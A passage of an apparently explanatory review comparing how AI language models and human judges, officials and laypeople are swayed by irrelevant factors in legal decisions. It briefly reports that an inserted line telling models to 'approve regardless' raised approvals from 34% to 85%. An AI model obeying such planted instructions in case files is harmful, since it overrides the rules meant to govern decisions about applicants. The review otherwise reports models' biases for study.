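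The researchers tested eight models on nine files about student appeals, loans and emergency triage, and asked for each decision 20 times. They report an effect size (h) of 0.003 for the models, which would shift a starting rate of 50% by about 0.15 percentage points. For people, they use a range of 0.3 to 0.8.

No person decided any of the nine files, so the human range comes from other experiments, mainly on framing. Two reviews of framing research found average effects of about 0.31. The high end relies on individual studies, such as one about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% of participants chose the cautious programme, compared with 22% when the same results were described as deaths. That is an h of about 1.05. But those participants chose between gambles, with no rule to follow and no hardship story.

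Chun and Elkins consider Steblay and colleagues' review the closest match and give an h of 0.30 to 0.45 for it. Yet inadmissible evidence is often relevant to guilt, while the hardship stories were written to be irrelevant to the decision. The wiretap experiment also shows that effects can vary too widely for a single range to capture. Its results work out at an h of 0.96 without an instruction and between 0.39 and 0.59 with one, while the criminal record had no clear effect. Among serving judges, the 16-point sympathy gap in the forged-visa experiment is an h of 0.32, but that case depended on a debatable point of law.

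A loan officer who must refuse anyone with a score below 680 has much less discretion to act on sympathy. Officers might bend the rule for a desperate applicant, or nearly all of them might refuse. If their h were 0.01, they would be about as resistant as the models.

The figure of 100 would be unreliable even if the human range were right, because it comes from dividing by a number near zero. The emotional appeals changed the models' approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to +1.4. At the models' approval rate of about 35%, a shift of 1.7 points is an h of roughly 0.04, and the low end of the human range is only about eight times that.

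The choice of experiment can also reverse the comparison. When Chun and Elkins added a line telling the models to approve regardless, the approval rate rose from 34% to 85%, a Cohen's h of 1.1. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was essentially unaffected. Anyone who compared that result with the same human range would conclude that models are more easily swayed than people.

Chun and Elkins acknowledge that their comparison is indirect and say the most important next step is to test people on the same files. That study need not be large, since about 350 decisions (39 loan officers with nine files each) would give it an 80% chance of detecting an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.3, if the decisions were independent.

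### What the models' results do show

The study is better evidence about the models themselves. When a clear rule settles a case, hardship stories barely affect their decisions. This held when the researchers stopped telling the models to ignore the stories, and when they asked for ordinary prose instead of a fixed format. In the hardest version, they removed the rules against personal stories and placed each story among the facts. Approvals rose by 2.4 points, with a plausible range from −1.1 to +5.8. The researchers treat shifts of up to 3 points as negligible, so this result doesn't rule out a shift they would consider important.

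When the researchers changed a decisive fact, the models answered correctly 82% of the time. The rate was at least 97% in several loan and triage files but only 44% in one student appeal. The models' resistance to emotional pleas in that student's case is not much of a strength, since they often failed to respond to the evidence too.

Emotional appeals also seem to sway models more when the rule is vague. In one extra case, a student had finished 40% of an assignment, and the model had to decide whether this was "substantial progress". Emotional appeals raised approvals by 8 points on average, which could be due to chance, but by 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 37 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Judges spend much of their time applying vague rules like this one, so the near-zero result for credit scores may not apply to their work.

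Results for five immigration cases fell in between. The average shift was 0.8 points, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance, but Llama-3-8B moved by 6 points. In a case about an asylum deadline, accounts of torture made no difference to any model. That is good if the deadline has no exceptions, but it would be a serious failure if the law excuses late applicants who were too traumatised to apply.

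### Models that play jurors

Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly moved in Chun and Elkins's main experiment, but it changed 26% of its verdicts when Wu added a defendant's statement to the invented criminal cases in JuryBench. Some of those verdicts might have changed anyway if the model had been asked again. The tasks also differed. Wu's cases were controversial by design, and the prompt told the models to "especially consider the speech from the defendant". The statements often included legal defences, so some of the changes were probably proper.

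Wu also examined what made a defendant's statement persuasive. An expert rated each statement's emotional power and remorse, and Wu scored how well the defendant's background matched the simulated juror's conservative or liberal politics. The match had the most consistent effect, with most models becoming more lenient when the defendant was likely to appeal to people who shared the juror's politics. Emotional power helped the defendant with a modest majority of models, and remorse with only a sizeable minority. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt.

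Favouring defendants from one's own political side would be a clear flaw in a real juror, but it is weaker evidence of a flaw in these models because Wu assigned each one a political identity and told it that its background might affect its decision. A model that ignored this role would have simulated a juror poorly. A court would have to test its own system without an assigned identity to find out whether it favours defendants for their politics.

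The 12 laypeople who decided 25 of the cases received the same statements as the models, so this comparison is more direct than one with human figures taken from other studies. More emotional statements made their verdicts milder, and more remorseful ones made them harsher. The most common reason they gave for a harsher verdict after the statement was that the remorse suggested guilt. Wu could not test whether they favoured defendants like themselves, because nearly all were politically moderate and they tended to overlook the defendant's background in the text.

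Whether the laypeople or the models were more persuadable depends on the measure. The laypeople changed 30% of their verdicts, a larger share than 15 of the 20 models did. But 14 of the models had a larger average shift in severity than the laypeople, because their changes were bigger or went more consistently in one direction. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed only 24% of its verdicts, but 17% became harsher and 7% milder, and its average shift was three times the laypeople's. Neither comparison is precise, because the human figures come from only 12 people.

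## Can students, laypeople or other professionals stand in for judges and officials?

Wu's twelve laypeople could plausibly have served as jurors but not as judges. Many studies of legal reasoning still test laypeople or law students instead of judges. These studies can provide a baseline for judges only if the substitutes make the same mistakes as judges.

A substitute population can match judges on the direction of an effect, its size, or the ranking of several effects, and each match must be tested separately. Suppose that sympathy shifts judges' decisions by 10 percentage points, an irrelevant number by 20 and a defendant's nationality by 4, while the same factors shift students' decisions by 5, 9 and 2. The students show the right directions and ranking, but their effects are only about half as large. A court could still use the student results to decide which flaw to warn its judges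 about first. The results would be misleading as a baseline for an AI system with a sympathy effect of 7 points, which is more biased than the students but less biased than the judges.

### Federal judges and law students

Spamann and Klöhn gave 91 students from elite US law schools the same war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided. The judges' decisions followed the defendant's character and not the precedent, and the reverse was true of the students. A researcher who had tested only students would have wrongly concluded that the precedent influenced judges more than the defendant's character did.

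The students and judges also worked differently. Spamann and Klöhn compared which documents participants opened, as a rough guide to their thinking, and what reasons they wrote. The groups differed on both measures by far more than chance would explain. These differences leave no obvious way to adjust the students' answers to stand in for the judges'. A researcher might have scaled up the students' sympathy effect if the students had read the file as judges did and only cared less about the defendant.

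The size of the gap is very uncertain because so few judges took part. Calculated as before, the margin of error is about 21 points for an effect among 91 students and 35 points for one among 31 judges. The margin for the difference between the groups is √(21² + 35²), or about 41 points. The judges' sympathy effect was 45 points, so if the students' effect was exactly zero, the true gap could be from 4 to 86 points.

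Larger experiments support the finding on precedent better than the finding on sympathy. In the experiments by Spamann et al. and by Klerman and Spamann, the law had little detectable effect on judges' decisions, so using students as stand-ins probably overstates its effect on judges in such experiments. But sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges in Klerman and Spamann's car-accident case, so students who ignored it would have matched them.

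The choice between students and judges as the baseline would have changed the assessment of GPT-4o. Given the same war-crimes materials, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, so it looks like an ordinary human decision-maker when compared with the students, but less biased and more rigid when compared with the judges. Posner and Saran (2025) suggest in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that the rigidity may be the real flaw, because experienced judges may depart from strict rules to avoid unjust results.

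In a 2023 draft, Spamann and Klöhn concluded without qualification that students cannot stand in for judges. The published version limits that conclusion to studies of legal reasoning. Students might still be adequate for other tasks, such as deciding whether a witness is telling the truth, but this experiment did not test any such tasks.

### Lawyers, students and the public

Practising lawyers are easier to recruit than judges and have more experience than students. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave two invented cases to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. (Elsewhere the paper gives 225 lawyers and 250 students, but only the figures used here add up to its total of 1,554 participants.) They tested whether people interpret a law to suit their cultural values, which they measured with four questions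 on matters such as equality and government interference.

In one case, the law banned leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people who crossed illegally. The other half read that they were building a border fence and meant to drink the water themselves. The defendants' identity does not affect whether a water container is debris. Yet among members of the public with hierarchical and individualist values, 77% found that the aid workers had broken the law and 41% found that the builders had. Among those with egalitarian and communitarian values, the figures were 52% and 74%.

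The other case concerned a police officer who had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre. Depending on the version, the centre either offered information on abortion services or counselled women against abortion. The officer did not know that the leak was illegal, and participants had to decide whether that was a defence.

The table shows how far participants' values shifted their decisions, in percentage points. A positive figure means participants leaned towards the result that suited their values.

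| Group | Water containers | Leaked information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

The public was clearly more biased than the judges, so a lay sample would have been a bad substitute. The students' bias was 12 points, about half the public's 22, although Kahan and colleagues' summary calls it "only modestly less pronounced" than the public's. Their further analysis also found that half was the best-supported estimate. But the margin of error is so wide that the students' true bias could be zero or as large as the public's. The study doesn't clearly separate students from judges either, since the gap between them is 17 points with a margin of error of about 18.

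An earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci makes it more likely that students and judges really do differ. As Kahan and colleagues describe it, participants ruled on whether to admit evidence about how well the death penalty deters crime. The students' rulings followed their politics, but the judges' did not.

Lawyers were the closest match to judges, but the evidence that the two groups are alike is weak. They differed by about 8 points, with a margin of error of 19, so lawyers could be as much as 27 points more biased than judges without the study detecting it.

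The judges' resistance to cultural bias was also limited to legal questions. When Kahan and colleagues asked them about risks such as global warming and legal marijuana, the judges divided along cultural lines, as the public did. A lay sample might therefore show how cultural values affect a judge's or official's view of a risk, but it would badly exaggerate their effect on how a judge reads a statute.

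### Which substitute for which flaw?

Using students in place of judges can understate some biases and overstate others. In the war-crimes appeal, students showed less sympathy bias than judges, while in Kahan and colleagues' cases they probably showed more cultural bias. So a researcher can't assume that judges are somewhat less biased than law students in every respect and halve every student effect. That would improve the estimate of cultural bias but worsen the estimate of sympathy bias.

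Legal training might explain both errors. It seems to suppress cultural loyalty, which leads judges with different values to opposite decisions. Sympathy can lead judges to the same decision, and Kahan and colleagues suggest that the sympathy effects in Wistrich and colleagues' experiments may reflect a shared professional sense of how a case ought to end. Students have had only part of that training, so they could show more cultural bias than judges and less of the shared sympathy. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies could also differ because of their materials, since one used a long file and the other used short cases.

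Practising lawyers are therefore the best available substitute when testing for political or cultural bias in legal interpretation. Neither study supports using a substitute to test for the effects of sympathy, because the students were poor stand-ins and Spamann and Klöhn did not test lawyers.

Lawyers also look like the best substitute for measuring noise. Hornuf and Klöhn (2018), in *Do judges hate speculators?*, gave short damages cases to 185 German judges, 170 lawyers and 259 law students. Participants decided whether to reduce the victim's damages on the ground that he was partly to blame for his loss. In two of the three cases, nothing in the facts justified a reduction, but 13% of judges, 12% of lawyers and 26% of students made one. At those rates, two randomly chosen judges would disagree about 23% of the time and two students about 38%, so a noise audit that used students would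 have made the judges look much less consistent than they were.

A lay sample would probably be even worse. In Kahan and colleagues' case of the leaked information, the public split almost evenly on whether the officer had broken the law, so two members of the public would disagree about half the time. Large majorities of the judges and lawyers agreed that the officer had broken it.

German lawyers may be unusually good substitutes, because they all complete the training that qualifies people to be judges. Retired judges and candidates in judicial exams have even more in common with serving judges, but the noise studies that used them did not include serving judges for comparison.

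### Officials and the public

In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer made the largest comparison between officials and ordinary citizens, combining 26 studies that had each run the same experiment on both the public and political elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the effect differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%), after correction for the number of tests. The contrast between judges and students would suggest a much larger gap.

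Guntermann and Lenz confirmed the result but found reason to doubt its importance, because two groups also respond alike when neither responds at all. They removed 23 comparisons that didn't test a real political treatment and combined similar ones. Of the remaining treatments, only 28 clearly affected the public and only 30 the elites. The two groups differed in their response to 43% of the treatments that affected the public and 63% of those that affected the elites.

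Those percentages are probably too high, because selecting the significant effects also tends to select exaggerated gaps. The original 12% is probably too low, because many of the experiments had few elite participants.

The public is a better guide to how officials rank their options. Among participants who received no treatment, Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 between the elites' answers and the public's, so choices that were popular with one group were usually popular with the other. But a correlation doesn't measure whether the levels match. If elites had approved every proposal 20 points less often, the correlation would have been the same.

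Choosing laypeople who resemble officials also helps. In surveys on foreign policy, Kertzer found correlations between elite and public opinion ranging from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. After he adjusted for demographic differences between the groups, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Researchers who have to test laypeople in place of officials should therefore at least match the two groups on characteristics such as age and education.

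These results apply best to officials who make policy. Officials who decide benefits claims apply detailed rules that most laypeople have never read. That work is closer to interpreting a statute, the task on which Kahan and colleagues found the public differed most from the professionals.

### Laypeople who predict reoffending

Laypeople have also stood in for judges in comparisons with risk tools such as COMPAS. In a 2018 study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave people recruited online a short description of a defendant, including age and criminal history, and asked whether the defendant would reoffend. The participants predicted fairly well compared with COMPAS, which seemed to show that an ordinary person could do the same task.

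Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the participants in Dressel and Farid's study probably succeeded because of its design. Dressel and Farid told them immediately after each prediction whether it was right. In 2020, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues reported considerably lower human accuracy without this feedback, and so did another team that year.

Feedback can raise accuracy even if people get no better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants reoffend, and that a participant who cannot tell them apart picks 60 at random and predicts that they will reoffend. On average, he will be right about 18 of the 30 who reoffend and 28 of the 70 who don't, which is 46% accuracy. After enough feedback, he notices that most defendants don't reoffend and starts to predict that for everyone. His accuracy rises to 70%, although he still cannot tell which defendants will reoffend.

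A judge who releases someone may learn what happened only months later, or never, and cannot learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The version without feedback is therefore closer to a judge's position. But laypeople still lack a judge's experience, which could make judges more accurate.

The tests were also easier than real cases because they gave participants only a few relevant facts. Judges have to find those facts among police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an objection by Sharad Goel and colleagues that such tidy information makes human predictions more accurate. A lay baseline could therefore be too high or too low for judges, and the experiments with laypeople can't show which.

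### Forecasts of what judges would do

A researcher could ask people who know the courts how judges would decide, instead of testing substitutes. But the law professors in Spamann and Klöhn's survey wrongly ranked precedent above sympathy as an influence on judges' decisions.

Hornuf and Klöhn found a mistake about the direction of an effect. Practising lawyers had told them that banks win cases against investors if they convince the judge that the investor was a reckless speculator. To test this, Hornuf and Klöhn wrote two versions of each of their three damages cases. The victim was a speculator in one version and someone else, such as a doctor or a long-term investor, in the other. They then asked another 123 lawyers and 247 students to forecast how many judges would reduce the damages in each version. The first figure in each cell is for the other victim and the second for the speculator.

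| Case | Judges' decisions | Lawyers' forecast | Students' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with no clear answer | 63%, 50% | 37%, 48% | 25%, 41% |
| 2, with no grounds for a reduction | 24%, 12% | 13%, 38% | 26%, 44% |
| 3, with no grounds for a reduction | 4%, 12% | 19%, 35% | 34%, 47% |

In every case, both lawyers and students forecast a bias against speculators, with an average expected gap of 17 percentage points among lawyers and 16 among students. The judges reduced speculators' damages 6 percentage points less often than other victims', with a margin of error of about 11 points. Their bias against speculators could be zero or a few points, but it is very unlikely to be as large as the forecasts.

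A forecast can look accurate and still be useless for measuring bias. In the first case, the lawyers expected 48% of judges to reduce a speculator's damages, and 50% did. But the lawyers also expected judges to be more generous to the doctor than to the speculator, and the judges were, if anything, less generous.

Part of the error may come from how Hornuf and Klöhn asked the question. They showed the forecasters both versions of a case and highlighted the difference, while each judge saw only one version. People who see that a researcher has changed a single detail may reasonably guess that the detail matters. A fairer test would show each forecaster only one version, as was done with the judges, and compare the average forecasts for the two versions.

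The American professors underestimated the influence of an irrelevant fact and the German lawyers overestimated it, so there is no standard correction for expert forecasts. The public's expectations are also unreliable. Kahan and colleagues cite polls in which about three-quarters of Americans say that judges decide according to their personal political views, but the judges in their experiment showed no sign of cultural bias in either case.

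Forecasts could easily mislead a ministry choosing an AI system. A system with a bias of 10 points against speculators would look fairer than German judges if the ministry relied on forecasts by the judges' colleagues, but it would probably be less fair than the judges Hornuf and Klöhn tested.

### AI models in place of people

A language model told to answer as a judge is cheaper than any human participant, but using one as the human baseline makes a comparison with AI circular, because both terms in D = E(AI) − E(human) would come from a model. If the same model supplies both, D measures only how much its answers change when someone tells it to answer as a judge. If sympathy doesn't affect the model's answers in either role, D is zero, whether sympathy would have moved real judges by 2 points or by 45.

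Posner and Saran tried and failed to make GPT-4o behave like the federal judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and also told it to take sympathy into account. It still followed precedent, and when it mentioned the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. A researcher who used these simulated judges would have missed the largest effect in the original experiment.

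Simulated people can also be too much alike. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a war game about a US-China crisis with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They then had three OpenAI models, all now old, simulate such teams, including the players' discussions. Real discussions involve disagreement, but the simulated ones had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Even describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the teams did. A noise audit of players like these would find little of the disagreement that comes from differences between people.

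The simulated teams matched the human experts on some of the 21 possible actions, in that the difference in how often they chose an action was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But with 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, a model could choose an action up to about 18 percentage points more or less often than the experts and still count as a match. The newer models also matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better substitute.

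The experts in this game were themselves stand-ins for officials. They played members of the US National Security Council, and although some had worked in government, the military or intelligence, others were academics. The study could therefore check how closely the models imitated the experts, but not how closely the experts imitated real officials.

The later war-game study *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis, and none of them ever chose to back down or accommodate the other side. The paper argues that such simulations are a powerful tool for studying strategy, but only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

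For judges, calibration would mean comparing simulated answers with real ones on cases the model has not seen. The war-crimes results have been public for years, so a current model may reproduce them because it has read about them, even if it cannot predict how judges would decide a new case. Researchers would need fresh answers from serving judges to test this, but the difficulty of getting those answers is the main reason to simulate judges.

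## What have direct comparisons between AI systems and human deciders found?

Some researchers have compared language models with real people, either by giving the models cases that people had already decided or by testing both on the same cases. Because a model can't stand in for the people in such a comparison, these studies come closest to measuring D, the AI's effect minus the human effect.

### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

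Posner and Saran repeated with AI two experiments first run on US federal judges. In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, unlike the 31 judges. They say the model followed the law more accurately than the judges. That is fair for the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant, but less clear for the precedent, which Spamann and Klöhn describe as weak. A good judge may give a weak precedent little weight, so following it closely isn't necessarily a better application of the law.

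The second replication used Klerman and Spamann's car-accident case, which turned on whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The accident happened in one of those states and the parties lived in the other. Each participant played a judge in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming uses a rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In this case, the rule and the standard pointed to different answers.

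In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran report that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, also made no errors, but older models varied widely.

The margin of error on the judges' 52% is about 13 points, so their score can't be distinguished from chance. But they weren't necessarily deciding at random. A judge who always applied the law of the accident state would score 50%, by getting every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong. A judge who always chose the law that gave the victim more money would also score about 50%. There are signs of both habits. Klerman and Spamann found that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the older rule instead, and that judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs under both the rule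 and the standard. In a 2021 draft, they also reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap.

The judges also worked alone, whereas federal judges normally have law clerks who research this kind of technical question. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a federal court would get the question wrong, even if it is a good estimate for judges without help.

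### Mistakes or discretion?

Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did, but they warn that some departures may be legitimate. Wyoming's rule has one correct answer, so a judge who gives another has normally made a mistake. Under South Dakota's standard, the judge must weigh several connections between the states and the dispute. If eight out of ten experienced lawyers would choose Nebraska law and two would choose Kansas law, a judge who chooses Kansas may be using discretion that the law allows. The "correct" answer is then only the most common one, and a model that always gives it agrees with most lawyers.

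At least some of the judges' departures look like mistakes, because the judges departed even from the rule, which left them no discretion. They departed more often under the standard than under the rule, as they would if discretion explained the departures, but the difference could be due to chance.

Posner thinks the models' strictness may be a weakness. In an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argued that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasons in published opinions, which may differ from what influenced the judges' decisions. The war-crimes experiment supports this explanation. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, so a model trained on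 such reasons would have little chance to learn to respond to it.

The comparison with students is a weaker argument. Judges differ from students in many ways, not all of which reflect well on judges. If responding to sympathy were a skill judges learn on the bench, experienced judges should respond to it more than new ones. In the forged-visa experiment, sympathy had about the same effect on both.

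If judges depart from the law to avoid injustice, we would expect them to do so more often when the law hurts the more deserving party. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence of this in the car-accident case, although their sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The idea that judges bend the law out of mercy fits the war-crimes appeal better. But the defendant's character was legally irrelevant to whether the decision should be upheld, so the judges who responded to it were not using discretion the law gave them.

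An error rate can't settle the dispute, because it counts careless mistakes and wise exceptions alike. To separate them, researchers could use many cases and have a panel of lawyers agree in advance which results the law permits in each. Departures from the usual answer would then count as discretion if they fell within the permitted range. If different judges departed from the usual answer in the same cases, that would also be evidence against carelessness, since careless departures would be spread more evenly across cases.

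### Law against justice in six experiments

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, examined the same conflict with more cases and more kinds of people. In each of their six vignette experiments, following a legal rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular case. Across about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

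Katz and Zamir found that people balanced legal rules and justice, while the models did not. Models instructed to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models instructed to decide according to justice disregarded the legal rules. Having to give reasons or seeing precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions.

These models applied the law strictly because the prompt told them to, and changing one instruction sent them to the opposite extreme, so the label "formalist" only partly fits them. A court that adopted such a system would choose between strict law and open-ended fairness when it wrote the prompt, probably without realising how much the wording mattered. Katz and Zamir found that the models became somewhat less rigid when the prompt told them to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what judges would do. Similar prompts did not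 work on GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal. Even with these prompts, the models in the six experiments remained far more rigid than people.

Part of the contrast could come from the models' consistency, because Katz and Zamir also found far less noise in the models than in people. Suppose a rule requires a landlord's claim to succeed, but fairness favours the tenant. If 100 judges weigh both and 60 find for the landlord, the group appears to balance law and fairness. A model could weigh them just as the average judge does, find the law slightly stronger and rule for the landlord in all 100 runs, which would make it appear to ignore fairness completely.

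Researchers could tell the difference by strengthening the tenant's case step by step and checking whether the model ever changes its answer. The models' written reasoning also largely ignored justice, which supports Katz and Zamir's interpretation. This evidence isn't conclusive because, as Posner warned in his lecture, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. The same warning applies to the judges in the war-crimes experiment.

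### The order of the evidence

The argument about discretion does not arise when the law clearly gives a factor no weight. The order in which a judge reads the evidence is a good example. If A and B are two pieces of evidence, probability theory says that

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B),

so someone who updates correctly reaches the same conclusion whichever comes first.

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT models with people on six real but simplified Polish criminal cases. Both rated the chance that the defendant was guilty from 1 to 10. The human ratings came from an earlier experiment in Poland, in which 120 people, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople, gave 715 final ratings. Versions of GPT-4o from May 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025 gave 720 ratings each. The incriminating evidence came first in half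 of the trials and last in the other half. Some participants and some model runs also gave a rating halfway through.

The table shows how many points higher the final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

| Who gave the rating | Final rating only | Halfway rating as well | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 people | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

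GPT-4o was about as biased as the people, and GPT-5.2 was clearly less biased than either. The people's bias was 1.3 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4.

This is one of the best-matched comparisons, because the cases, the question and the procedure were nearly the same. But the people read the cases in Polish and the models read an English translation. The human figure also combines judges with other participants. If the four groups were equally large, there were about 30 judges, and the margin of error for judges alone would be about 0.8 points. If their average also matched the overall human average, their order effect could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.1 points. GPT-5.2 is probably less affected by order than Polish judges, but the results don't show by how much.

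The halfway rating affected people and GPT-4o differently. It made people react more strongly to whatever they read last, so it lowered their final ratings when the exonerating evidence came last and raised them when the incriminating evidence did. GPT-4o's final ratings rose in both orders, by 0.7 and 1.3 points. A court that asked such a model for a preliminary view before the model had read the whole file would therefore get higher guilt ratings, whichever evidence came last. This difference can't be seen from the size of the order effect alone, which was 1.8 points for both GPT-4o and people with a halfway rating.

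Bessis and colleagues also tried three prompts that might reduce the bias. Telling the models to act as legal experts did not reliably change the order effect in either one. Telling them to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's effect by 0.3 points but did not reduce GPT-5.2's. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case increased its effect by 0.4 points, roughly doubling it. Courts would presumably want an AI adviser to justify its conclusions, so a test without that instruction could understate the bias in its advice.

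### Models on a mock jury

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment by Fraser and colleagues (2023), with AI models in place of the human jurors. The models read the same eight-page transcript that the people had read, from a sexual assault trial. Its 24 versions varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers and how long the alleged victim had waited to report the assault. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, each gave 768 responses.

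The models gave a higher average probability of guilt than the human jurors did (64% compared with 59%), but they returned guilty verdicts less often (21% of the time compared with 49%). They apparently applied a higher standard of proof, which could well be a strength because criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The models showed some of the same biases as people. White defendants fared worse than Black defendants with both, and the odds of a guilty verdict from the models were 1.58 times as high for White defendants. The number of accusers had a much larger effect. Having five accusers instead of one multiplied those odds by 18, which at a 21% conviction rate means guilty verdicts in roughly 38% of cases instead of 3%. Accusations by several people may be good evidence, though, so this is a bias only if the law tells jurors to disregard them. The models were also more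 likely to convict after a short delay in reporting and when the defendant was a dentist instead of a landscaper, but neither factor had a robust effect on the human jurors.

The materials used for humans and models matched more closely than the procedures did. Before giving a verdict, the models had to answer nine extra questions, including one about how worried they were about appearing racist. That question could have made them more lenient towards Black defendants, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and Claude had shown the same bias in a pilot study before Sun and colleagues added the questions.

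The models' ratings of guilt varied much less than people's. The standard deviation was 2.7 points for Claude, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1-preview, compared with 22 to 32 for the human jurors, depending on the version. Claude's ratings varied so little partly because it hardly responded to the case. Its estimate of guilt changed little even when the number of accusers rose from one to five.

### Altered Chinese judgments without a human group

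*LLMs on Trial* has far more material than any of these studies but no matched human group. It took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. This produced 177,100 case descriptions for 16 models, most of them small or medium-sized. At temperature zero, changing a fact that should not matter altered the sentence more than 15% of the time on average. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at that setting showed more significant biases than chance would explain.

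These figures can show that a model is biased and in which direction, and they can help a court choose between models. No judge sentenced the altered cases, so the figures can't show whether the model is more biased than a Chinese judge. Judges sentenced only the original defendants, and nobody knows what sentence each would have received if that defendant had been a woman or a poor man.

Earlier research on Chinese courts doesn't provide a comparable human baseline either. It has found, for example, that defendants registered as rural residents receive harsher sentences, and the models whose sentences changed with registration status also tended to be harsher on rural defendants. But rural and urban defendants in court records may also differ in ways that the records omit, whereas the altered cases given to the models differ in only one fact. If courts gave rural defendants sentences three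 months longer and a model added two months, the model could still be more biased, because part of the courts' three months might reflect real differences between the crimes.

The number of statistically significant biases is also a poor measure of how unfair a model is. A very small effect can be significant if the model's answers hardly vary, while random variation can hide a large one. Models with less consistent answers showed fewer significant biases, and models also showed fewer when run at a higher temperature. The study suggests that randomness may be masking the bias. A court that chose the model with the fewest significant biases could therefore end up with the least consistent one.

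The models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, and were mostly too harsh. An error that large is a good reason not to use these models for sentencing, whatever their biases. However, the models that came closest to the real sentences also showed more bias. They may have learned the courts' prejudices along with their sentencing practice.

### Published experiments in the training data

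A model's training text may include the experiments that researchers later use to test it. Spamann and Klöhn's paper has been public since 2016, but it describes judges who responded to sympathy, and GPT-4o did the opposite, so simply copying the published result can't explain its behavior. The car-accident paper is a bigger concern because it treats one answer as legally correct in each version, and a model trained on the paper could give those answers without working out the law.

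The human results that Bessis and colleagues used appeared in 2025, so the GPT-4o version from May 2024 can't have learned from them. GPT-5.2 could have, and it was the less biased model. It may instead have been less biased because newer models often reason better, but the study can't separate the two explanations.

Altering published cases makes a model less likely to recall them, but it also means that the model and the people it is compared with have decided different cases. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, changed the names, settings and numbers in published cases before giving them to five models from 2025. In one test, the models ordered a prestigious company to pay between 1.6 and 3.0 times as much compensation as an ordinary company for the same discrimination. Liu compared this with a human ratio of 3.0, but that ratio came from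 a review of other research, and nobody had asked people to decide Liu's case. A researcher could avoid this trade-off by giving the model both the original and an altered version. If the model shows the same bias in both, recall is an unlikely explanation, and the researcher can still use the original to compare the model with people.

### Prompts and repeated runs

A model's results depend on the prompt, as Katz and Zamir's work with different instructions showed, and on how researchers present the cases. When Sun and colleagues showed GPT-4o and o1-preview two transcripts side by side that differed only in the defendant's race, neither model showed a racial bias. When the models saw one transcript at a time, both rated White defendants as more likely to be guilty. The Swiss survey on citizenship found the reverse in people, who showed their bias when they compared two applicants and hid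 it when they judged one. A format that reveals bias in people can therefore conceal it in a model, so using the same format for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

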